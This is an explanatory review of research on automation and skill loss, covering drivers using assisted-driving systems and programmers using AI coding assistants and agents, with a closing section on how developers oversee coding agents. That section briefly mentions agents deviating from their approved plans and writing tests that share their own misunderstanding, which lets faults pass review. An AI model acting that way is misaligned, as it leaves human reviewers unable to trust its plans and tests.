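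These takeovers were not urgent, however, and most of the drivers began doing other things to some extent as they got used to the automation. Practice may not change where people look. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, another study on public roads, people watched the road no more closely after their fourth takeover request of the day than after their first.

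Some drivers keep supervising even when they are allowed to look away. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight assessors from the Dutch driving-test authority, who train its examiners, as they used a simulated Level 3 system for speeds up to 60 km/h in real traffic jams. The researchers told them they could take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road as long as they were ready to take over when asked. They still watched the traffic, looked for the reason behind each takeover request and sometimes took over before the system asked, to keep traffic flowing.

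This suggests that a Level 3 driver can stay on the loop, but it is weak evidence that ordinary drivers will. The assessors were experts, used the system only briefly and had to describe their thoughts aloud with an experimenter beside them, all of which would keep most people alert. They also sat in the back of the car with a dummy steering wheel and a video view of the road, knowing someone else was driving.

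### When no warning comes

A Level 2 system may fail without warning, and even a driver who is watching the road may then have too little time to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend. All 32 participants ended up in the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to move their hands to the wheel. Since every participant failed, the task itself was probably too difficult, regardless of their skill.

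Even when a car warns its driver, the warning may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. The cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane, less than a fifth of the average takeover time.

Most everyday takeovers are less dramatic, and the driver starts them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings from 364 people using Level 2 systems on ordinary trips. They examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the same lane or behind the same car, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. But the typical lead was only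 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off.

The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, so a measure that stops at takeover would miss the most dangerous part.

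The same thing could easily happen without automation, because a car keeps closing on the one ahead for a moment after its driver starts to brake. Wang and Zhou did not compare these takeovers with emergencies in manual driving, so the result does not show that automation slowed anyone's reactions. Their recordings also came from equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and many contributors were probably enthusiasts. Most importantly, a collection of takeovers leaves out hazards the driver never noticed.

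### What US investigators found after fatal crashes

Crash investigations cover those missing cases. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two collisions from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night at over 70 mph. Three people died in the two crashes. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

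In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. The car travelled about 167 metres in the five seconds before the crash. During that time he looked ahead for a total of at most 0.4 seconds and spent most of the rest looking at the centre screen. The car's driver-monitoring camera still classified him as attentive, because the system treated a driver as distracted only after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. The system had alerted him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

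Another driver, in a vehicle without cruise control, had approached the same stationary car moments earlier and changed lanes in time. That is only one comparison, but it suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Ford's camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, so she could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

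The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. This judgement about their state of mind is hard to verify, because people also crash while looking at screens or phones in cars they are driving by hand. The finding about the monitoring system is more secure, since it rests on recorded data and tests of the camera. The board recommended that Ford make the system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The crashes provide no evidence about the drivers' skill at braking or steering, because neither driver tried to brake or steer.

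NHTSA has been investigating Ford's BlueCruise since April 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 cars (NHTSA, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2025). Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more (65 mph according to the NTSB), because the sensors might mistake something else for an obstacle. Many owners who complained had not expected this and had to brake hard. A driver who doesn't know about such a limit may wait for the car to slow down and lose the seconds needed to stop it. NHTSA said it would evaluate drivers' ability to respond when the system reaches its limits, and it was still gathering evidence from Ford in June 2025 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

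NHTSA had already dealt with a similar problem at Tesla. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, did too little to keep drivers engaged. The recall added more alerts and checks through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened another into whether the update had worked.

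## Do drivers get worse at driving after months or years of automation?

People who say that automation makes drivers worse may mean that drivers pay less attention while the system is on, or that they bring new habits such as following too closely back to manual driving. They may also mean skill decay, where drivers can no longer handle a car as well as they once could. Someone who reads messages while the car steers may still drive well when the system is off, and someone who follows too closely can drop back as soon as a passenger complains, but a driver who has lost skill needs practice to regain it.

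There is good evidence that drivers' attention falls, at least with systems that steer continuously. The evidence on habits covers only short periods, and there is very little evidence on skill.

### Attention while the system is on

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, and MIT. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area commuters for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and cameras that recorded how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or pressed buttons while driving on highways. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers grouped the drivers by whether they took part before the updates (group A), between them (B) or after them (C).

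| Share of driving time spent on such distractions | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist at first but later became more distracted with it than without it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its members drove more than twice as much as either other group, and their training stressed the system's benefits, while the others' training stressed its limits. Group C also had different software, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

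The apparent growth in distraction comes from very little driving. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total, and group A used it for one hour. The overall rise in group A could be due to chance. Group C's figures are more reliable because they come from almost 26 hours with the system, but they show high distraction that hardly changed over time.

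In AAA's *Trust but Verify*, 30 drivers also tended to pay less attention after using assistance systems for six to eight weeks, although they used the systems more when the highway was less demanding. *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020) found that 30 people who used a simulated Level 3 system in six sessions came to watch the road less and spend more time on other activities. At Level 3, this is a problem only if it makes the next takeover worse.

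The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) had a more encouraging result. Four groups, 48 people in total, each made four simulator drives over about two weeks. One group had no assistance, and the others had cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead, lane-keeping assistance, or both. From the second drive onwards, people with cruise control tended to look through the windscreen more than those without it, apparently because they no longer had to check their speed.

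The results probably differ from those of the Volvo trial because drivers in the simulator still had to steer. The simulator's lane-keeping system vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and nudged the car back if it crossed the line. Pilot Assist steers continuously, which frees the driver to do other things. People may also behave better in a laboratory than on their way to work.

The Federal Highway Administration researchers also wanted to know why drivers with automation sometimes respond badly in an emergency. Responses should get worse with experience if automation teaches bad habits, but improve if the problem is that new users misunderstand the system. In the first and last drives, a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled onto it. Between those drives, the crash rate fell from 100% to 67% in the group with both systems and from 92% to 75% in the group with no automation,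 but rose from 75% to 92% in the group with lane-keeping alone. None of these changes was statistically significant. Overall, more than 80% of drivers hit the obstacle, so the test was too difficult to reveal a modest change in either direction.

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems. It concluded that drivers pay less attention and are less aware of the situation with these systems than when driving manually, but that the evidence on engagement and mental workload is mixed.

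Drivers are also poor judges of their own attention. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people completed a simulated drive of about six kilometres. Those using automation rated their situation awareness higher than those driving by hand, but took longer to react to hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The experiment is part of a larger project on automation and skill decay, but it covered only a short trip and did not test whether drivers' skills had declined.

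### Habits that drivers bring back to manual driving

Drivers may copy the way an automated car follows other traffic. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues tested this in a simulator for *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2020), as part of L3Pilot, a European project on Level 3 driving. They first recorded how closely people followed another car when driving manually. The automated system then followed at a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds (about 9 or 27 metres at 40 mph) before the driver took over again.

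The researchers analysed data from 28 drivers, who followed the vehicle ahead more closely after automation than before it, especially when the automated car had kept the shorter gap. The drivers did not seem to notice the change. It made no clear difference whether they had been free to watch the road or had been playing a game on a screen, which is surprising if people learn the shorter gap by watching the car keep it.

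Every participant used automation, and the manual drive used for comparison always came first, so some of the change may reflect growing confidence in the simulator. A group that drove by hand throughout would have shown how much. But growing confidence would not explain why the shorter automated gap had a larger effect. The earlier research on adaptive cruise control that Louw and colleagues review is inconsistent. One study found that people followed more closely after using it, and another found no change in speed or distance.

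Following too closely is dangerous, but it is not evidence that a driver has lost skill. Louw and colleagues cite research in which drivers who preferred shorter gaps tended to be better at matching their braking to the situation.

Distraction may become a habit too. In the Volvo trial, the odds that a driver was distracted while driving by hand rose by 39% in group A and 53% in group C between the first and second fortnights, but did not rise in group B. Automation might have made people more careless in general, but they might equally have relaxed as they got used to a borrowed car fitted with cameras. Everyone in the trial had access to automation, so its results can't separate these explanations.

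L3Pilot also produced a report on long-term use, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2021). It covers three studies that followed people through repeated use of an automated motorway system, and their trust grew as they got used to it. The project studied manual driving only while drivers were taking back control or right after. Even for that period, the researchers concluded that they needed more evidence on whether and how automation changes manual driving.

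### Do drivers lose the underlying skill?

Some drivers believe they have become worse at driving. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, and declining skill was one of four main themes. Most examples concerned parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Another driver said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera".

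These accounts make some loss of skill plausible, because people struggled with a task they had previously found easy. But nobody watched them park, and there is no record of how well they parked before they had cameras. An unfamiliar car is also harder to park, even with a camera. The man's account of his wife's experience is second-hand, and people may remember one embarrassing attempt and forget the uneventful ones.

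Several of the accounts describe a misplaced expectation rather than a lost ability. One driver was so used to a blind-spot indicator that, in a car without one, they took the absence of a signal to mean that the lane was clear. This driver may still be able to look over their shoulder and judge the gap. Forgetting that the car won't do this for them is much easier to correct than lost judgement.

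The interviews can't show how common or how large a decline is. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, classified advertisements and email lists, and 73% had owned their current car for less than two years. Some had hardly used the assistance systems. Drivers' reports could also understate the problem, since they may not notice a loss of skill while the car brakes for them. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that over-reliance eventually causes drivers to lose the skill of keeping a safe distance, but their evidence of lost skill comes mainly from parking with reversing cameras, which don't control the car.

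*Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) came closer to measuring skill before and after automation. In this simulator experiment, 48 people made eight drives on three days within a week. Thirty drove by hand for about 40 minutes, used a lane-keeping system for about 80 minutes, and then drove by hand for another 40. The other 18 drove by hand throughout. Everyone did touchscreen tasks during all but the first and last drives.

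Miller measured how much the car wandered within its lane. According to Miller's statistical model, wandering rose by about 16% in the automation group between the last manual drive before automation and the first one after it. In the control group, it fell by about 9% over the same period.

Eighty minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to steer, and longer glances away from the road are a better explanation. The average glance at the touchscreen rose from 1.54 seconds before automation to 1.90 seconds after it, while the control group's average stayed at 1.50 seconds. Drivers who look away for longer will wander more, however well they steer.

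The final drive, which had no touchscreen tasks, supports this reading. The automation group wandered only about 4% more than in its first drive, so it had lost little of its initial skill. The control group, which had spent twice as long steering the simulator by hand, wandered about 13% less than in its first drive, and this improvement accounts for most of the remaining gap.

### The missing before-and-after test

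A limited search found no studies that tested the same drivers' manual skill before and after months of automation. The AAA trial assessed people before, during and after several weeks of using automation. But its driving tests, as the AAA Foundation (2023) describes them, measured mental workload through brain activity and responses to a signal, not how well people drove.

The British review has a similar gap. It covered how well people understand Level 2 systems and what difficulties they have using them, but not their manual skill after years of use. Only five of its 59 studies followed drivers in everyday use over extended periods, and only one took place in the UK. The reviewers for the Department for Transport called for long-term studies with larger samples and comparison groups, more research on everyday driving, and work on British roads.

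To settle the question, researchers could recruit experienced drivers who are new to automation and randomly assign them to spend at least a year either using a Level 2 system whenever possible or driving by hand. Everyone would take the same manual driving test at the start, after six months and at the end. It should cover steering, emergency braking, merging into traffic and spotting hazards early. Researchers would tell drivers that all assistance was off and give them time to get used to the test car, so that errors caused by wrong expectations about the car were not mistaken for lost skill. Another test after two weeks of manual driving would show how quickly drivers regained any skill they had lost.

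The study would have to be much larger than those above. If a year of automation lowered scores by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would need about 90 in each group if the first test predicted later scores well (a correlation of 0.7). The Volvo trial had nine or ten drivers in each group.

It would also be hard to persuade people to go a year without using a feature they had paid for. Comparing owners who use automation heavily with those who seldom use it would be cheaper, but it could easily mislead, because differences that existed before anyone used automation could be mistaken for its effects. Miller found that the drivers who trusted the lane-keeping system most already had riskier driving habits.

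Any loss among experienced drivers may be modest, because Level 2 systems leave them with plenty of practice. Participants in the Volvo trial drove by hand more than three-fifths of the time even on highways, where automation is easiest to use, so the rates of decay measured in people who have stopped doing a task altogether don't apply to them. Emergency manoeuvres are an exception, because most people hardly ever practise them even without automation. A car that drove itself on nearly every trip would take away much more of that everyday driving practice.

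### New drivers

A new driver with an assisted car may never build the skill. One of the Australian interviewees raised this concern and argued that people should learn without the systems so that they know what to do when they don't have them. This is one person's opinion, and the experiments offer little evidence on it because Miller's youngest participant was 26 and the average age in each of the Volvo groups was over 40.

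Miller's control group suggests how the problem could arise. People who kept steering got better at it, while those who handed it over did not. For an experienced driver, this meant missing some practice in an unfamiliar simulator, but a beginner could miss learning to judge speed, hold a lane in a bend and anticipate what other drivers will do.

The effect probably depends on what the system does. A warning leaves the task to the driver and adds feedback, which could help a beginner learn. One Australian participant kept further back from other cars to avoid setting off the collision warning, and Louw and colleagues cite research showing that repeated use of warning systems made people better at perceiving risks. A system that steers continuously takes over the task, so it is more likely than a warning to stop drivers from developing the skill.

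To find out whether automation keeps beginners from learning to drive well by hand, researchers would need to follow newly licensed drivers with and without continuous steering and cruise control, and compare their manual driving after a year or two. A before-and-after test can't detect this effect because beginners have no earlier skill to compare with.

Massachusetts commissioned a report, *Impact of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) on Road Safety* (Pradhan, Hungund and Sullivan, 2022), that considers what these systems mean for driver education and licensing. The British reviewers suggest driving schools as one place to teach people what the systems do and what remains the driver's responsibility. Downes notes that licensed drivers, unlike pilots, don't have to update or test their skills when they start using a car with advanced automation. Lessons about a system's limits would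 help new drivers know when to take over, but they would still need practice at driving by hand to take over well.

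## What do programmers fail to learn when AI writes the code?

There is little evidence on whether automation keeps new drivers from learning to drive. In programming, researchers have studied the same question with experiments that randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help or none. Most found that people who had an AI write the code finished the task but understood less of the code.

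### The skills a reviewer needs

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) distinguishes four coding skills and treats three as especially important for overseeing AI. Reviewers must read code to see what it does, debug it to find out why it fails, and understand the concepts behind a library (ready-made code for a particular kind of job) to judge whether a program uses it properly. The fourth skill is writing code. Remembering exact syntax, which is part of that skill, matters less because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

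Even so, people learn the other three skills largely by writing code. For example, the Python library Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a download. Programmers using Trio have to put "await" before certain instructions, or those instructions never run. Someone who leaves it out gets a warning and has to work out what the warning means to fix the program. If an AI assistant adds "await", the programmer has no reason to think about it, and may later not notice when it is missing from someone else's code.

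*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people who can write code do not automatically become good at debugging it. Beginners often make a superficial change and run the program again, with no theory of what is wrong.

### The Trio trial

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. All participants had the instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or more, so the trial is about learning a new tool rather than learning to program.

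Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, code reading and concepts without AI. The researchers checked screen recordings for cheating, because in two early pilots between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI had used it.

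The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that worked without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Cohen's d, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.738. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the AI group would beat only about 23% of the other group. With 26 people in each group, the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.3.

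The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, but the people without AI had more errors to fix. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio's own concepts. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, and they did not vary the number of errors to test the effect.

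### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers also sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of working | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
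| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, so using an assistant doesn't necessarily reduce learning.

But people chose these ways of working. Someone who already understood the ideas, or was more curious about Trio, might ask better questions and also do better on the quiz. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises the same concern, and Anthropic does not claim that the way of working caused the scores. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A proper test would assign people to a way of working at random.

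The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, points out a problem with the idea that people learn from errors. Among the AI users, those who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and ran into the most errors, yet they scored lowest. The idea could still be right if people learn from an error only when they fix it themselves. Those who asked only about concepts also made many errors, but fixed them on their own.

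Retyping the AI's code doesn't seem to help programmers learn. Nine AI users pasted in the assistant's code and nine retyped it, and the two groups had about the same quiz scores. Learning probably depends on deciding what to write.

### What students remember two days later

The Trio quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) quizzed students after a set of programming exercises and again 48 hours later. They analysed results from 55 computer science undergraduates, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C, who had half an hour for three short C exercises. Of these, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. In both quizzes, the students answered the same ten questions from memory about the exercises and their own code.

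| Average score | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was there from the start and did not clearly widen, which suggests that students with ChatGPT learned less rather than forgot faster. This looks like a failure of skill formation rather than skill decay. But two days is a short time, and answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the material.

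One question required students to reproduce a line of their submitted code. Straight afterwards, 85% of those without AI could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. People naturally remember a line better if they wrote it, but remembering it doesn't show whether they could find a fault in it, as a reviewer must.

Students without AI also spent longer on the exercises, about 24 minutes compared with 16. Bergh and Vassar can't tell whether these students remembered more because they thought harder or because they spent more time with the material. Using ChatGPT would have caused the difference either way, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the extra time explains it, students could use ChatGPT and then spend the minutes they saved studying the code.

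### When an agent does the work

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, since agents leave even less for the person to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues come closest to testing this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

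The agent users built a better game in less time than the chatbot users, but understood their code less well. On 12 questions about it, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. The gap was slightly larger than in the Trio trial, but the tests were too different to show that agents do more harm than chat assistants.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, using only the chatbot. The agent users did no worse, and on average slightly better, because they started from better code. They did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, which the researchers take as a sign that weak understanding held the agent users back. That comparison is shaky because a student who built an equally good game without an agent was probably a stronger programmer to begin with. So the study shows a clear loss of understanding but no clear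 loss of ability to change the code, at least for small additions to a simple game.

It also shows why a manager might not notice the problem. Among chatbot users, students who knew more about web programming built better games. With the agent, nearly everyone did well, so you could no longer tell from a game how much the student knew. The same can happen with experienced developers. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them use an agent on unfamiliar code. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well.

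Reviewing the agent's changes may be a poor substitute for writing the code. The seven students who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, which was below the average for chatbot users. The six who at some point let changes through by typing the next request averaged 62%, though part of the difference between the two groups may be that these six had known less beforehand.

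None of these experiments directly measured how well people can supervise AI. A direct test would involve giving participants a realistic AI-written code change that contains a fault and seeing whether they catch and correct it in time. The Trio quiz comes closest because it includes debugging.

### Criticism and contrary results

According to jenniferplusplus, the Trio trial can't support any conclusion about AI and learning because the two groups worked under such different conditions. Everyone had to code in a browser-based interview tool that seemed to lack code completion, a standard feature that fills in routine syntax. The AI assistant made up for this in one group, but the other group had no such help and was probably under more stress.

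This is a good reason to distrust the speed comparison. It is a weaker objection to the quiz result, because worse tools and more stress would normally lower the scores of the group without AI, but that group scored higher. The poor tools could have raised its scores only by making people think harder about the code. Shen and Tamkin had also added hints on ordinary Python syntax after people in a pilot got stuck on it.

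The trial has other, more serious limits. It lasted about an hour, while learning a skill takes months or years. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for their job.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that they may learn more overall if they complete more tasks. A developer who learns 75% as much from each task with AI would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The quiz scores in the Trio trial give about the same ratio (50 to 67), but the AI group worked only about 9% faster. Goedecke replies that many of them wasted time retyping the AI's code, and that the rest were 25% faster, which would nearly make up the difference. However, the calculation assumes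 that a little knowledge of many tasks is as useful as a thorough knowledge of fewer, and a reviewer tracing a difficult fault may need thorough knowledge.

Goedecke also notes that GPT-4o was already dated. A better model would make fewer mistakes and so leave learners fewer errors to fix, but it might also explain things better. Learners could end up learning more or less than they did with GPT-4o.

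Some trials found no harm. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners learning Python completed more tasks with an AI code generator and did no worse on later tasks without it. It also cites Bassner and colleagues (2026), whose students got better exercise scores with AI but did not learn more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

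Access to AI therefore doesn't always reduce learning. The argument that it harms learning is strongest when people let the AI do the work they would have learned from, as coding agents encourage them to do.

### Where future reviewers will train

Junior developers have traditionally learned much of their trade on the job, by writing routine code and fixing what they broke. If employers hire fewer of them, fewer people will get this practice, even if those who are hired use AI sensibly.

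In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined US payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young people arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

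This figure covers every exposed occupation, including customer service, not just junior programmers, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out computer jobs. They stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT appeared.

Canadian data give another reason for caution about blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study that compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. If AI were the main cause, we would expect hiring to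 fall more in the jobs it could more easily replace.

In coding-intensive jobs, the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. It had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, suggested that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted. Junior hiring may recover if that explains the drop, but if AI is responsible, it will probably keep falling as the tools improve. Either way, graduates who can't find a programming job miss the practice it would have given them.

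Programmers could get some of that practice elsewhere. Goedecke suggests that software engineers may one day need to set aside perhaps a fifth of their time to study their code, much as doctors take courses throughout their careers. Universities could also teach review directly. Pădurean and colleagues tried this with 917 students in an introductory programming course in Auckland. Whenever the AI assistant produced a correct solution, the software tried to replace it with one containing a small bug, so students usually had to fix the code themselves to finish.

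Students edited the code directly more often when they hit one of these planted bugs than when their own unclear prompt had caused the failure, and their next attempt was more likely to work. Many said the exercises gave them useful practice in reading, reviewing and debugging code. But the study didn't compare them with students who hadn't done the exercises, so it doesn't show that the exercises made them better reviewers.

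## Can experienced developers still review code they no longer write?

Developers who learned to program before coding agents existed got the practice that beginners may now miss, but they could still lose their reviewing skill through disuse. The Trio trial tested people on a library they had never used, so it doesn't show whether someone with ten years' experience keeps the ability to find faults in familiar kinds of code.

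Many of these developers now write much less code by hand. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it. The company's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had not personally written any code for about five months.

### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). The study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, the company's AI model, but may lose those skills by relying on it. Bainbridge had made essentially the same argument about process plants.

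Staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they still had a lot to check.

One engineer explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the whole system works, because they read plenty of documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and that they lose this practice and learn much less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI how to use it, and has to look up things they could once have recalled instantly.

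Some of the worried staff cared less about losing the skills than about being unable to use AI safely without them. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might propose. It takes experience to see what is wrong with such a proposal. A senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way".

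Others were not worried. One said working with AI still made them think problems through and had even sped up their learning. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. A third admitted their skills were fading, but no longer needed them and thought they could get them back if necessary.

People can often relearn a skill quickly, but they have to know that they need to. A reviewer who overlooks a fault gets no warning at the time and approves the code.

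Some staff compared coding agents to high-level programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. One pointed out that most engineers lost their deep understanding of memory as a result. They could do without it because a compiler (the program that translates their code into machine instructions) follows fixed rules and seldom needs checking. A coding agent, however, has to guess whatever the request leaves out. In May 2026 Claude clearly succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, according to Anthropic, which used Claude to judge the sessions. The comparison with compilers will become more convincing if this continues, but at that success rate coding agents still need a great deal of supervision on such tasks.

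The staff study doesn't give the number of people on each side. Its participants were volunteers whose answers were not anonymous, so some may have been reluctant to tell the company that makes Claude that they could no longer check Claude's work.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts, which don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Between February and August 2025, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. People's messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder. People were intervening less, but this doesn't show that they had become less able to.

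### How developers oversee coding agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Most of the oversight the developers described took place before or after the agent did its work.

Before the agent starts, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They draft a plan with it and split the job into small pieces that they can test separately. One developer sometimes writes the crucial part by hand and leaves the rest to the agent. This preparation takes skill, because a developer who doesn't know how the parts of a program depend on each other will struggle to divide the work sensibly.

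The developers whom Park and colleagues observed seldom watched the agent while it worked, probably because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some used the waiting time to supervise other agents on separate tasks. When an agent made a mistake, explaining the mistake to it often didn't help, and one interviewed developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

How carefully developers reviewed the finished code depended on what it was for. One approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One spent quite a bit of time trying to understand the code just to change something like a font size. Each time the agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed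 something else.

To save time, they used four shortcuts, each of which can let faults through.

| Shortcut | How a fault could get through |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent doesn't follow the plan |
| Rely on the code passing its tests | The tests don't cover the faulty case, or the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | The fault is in a detail |
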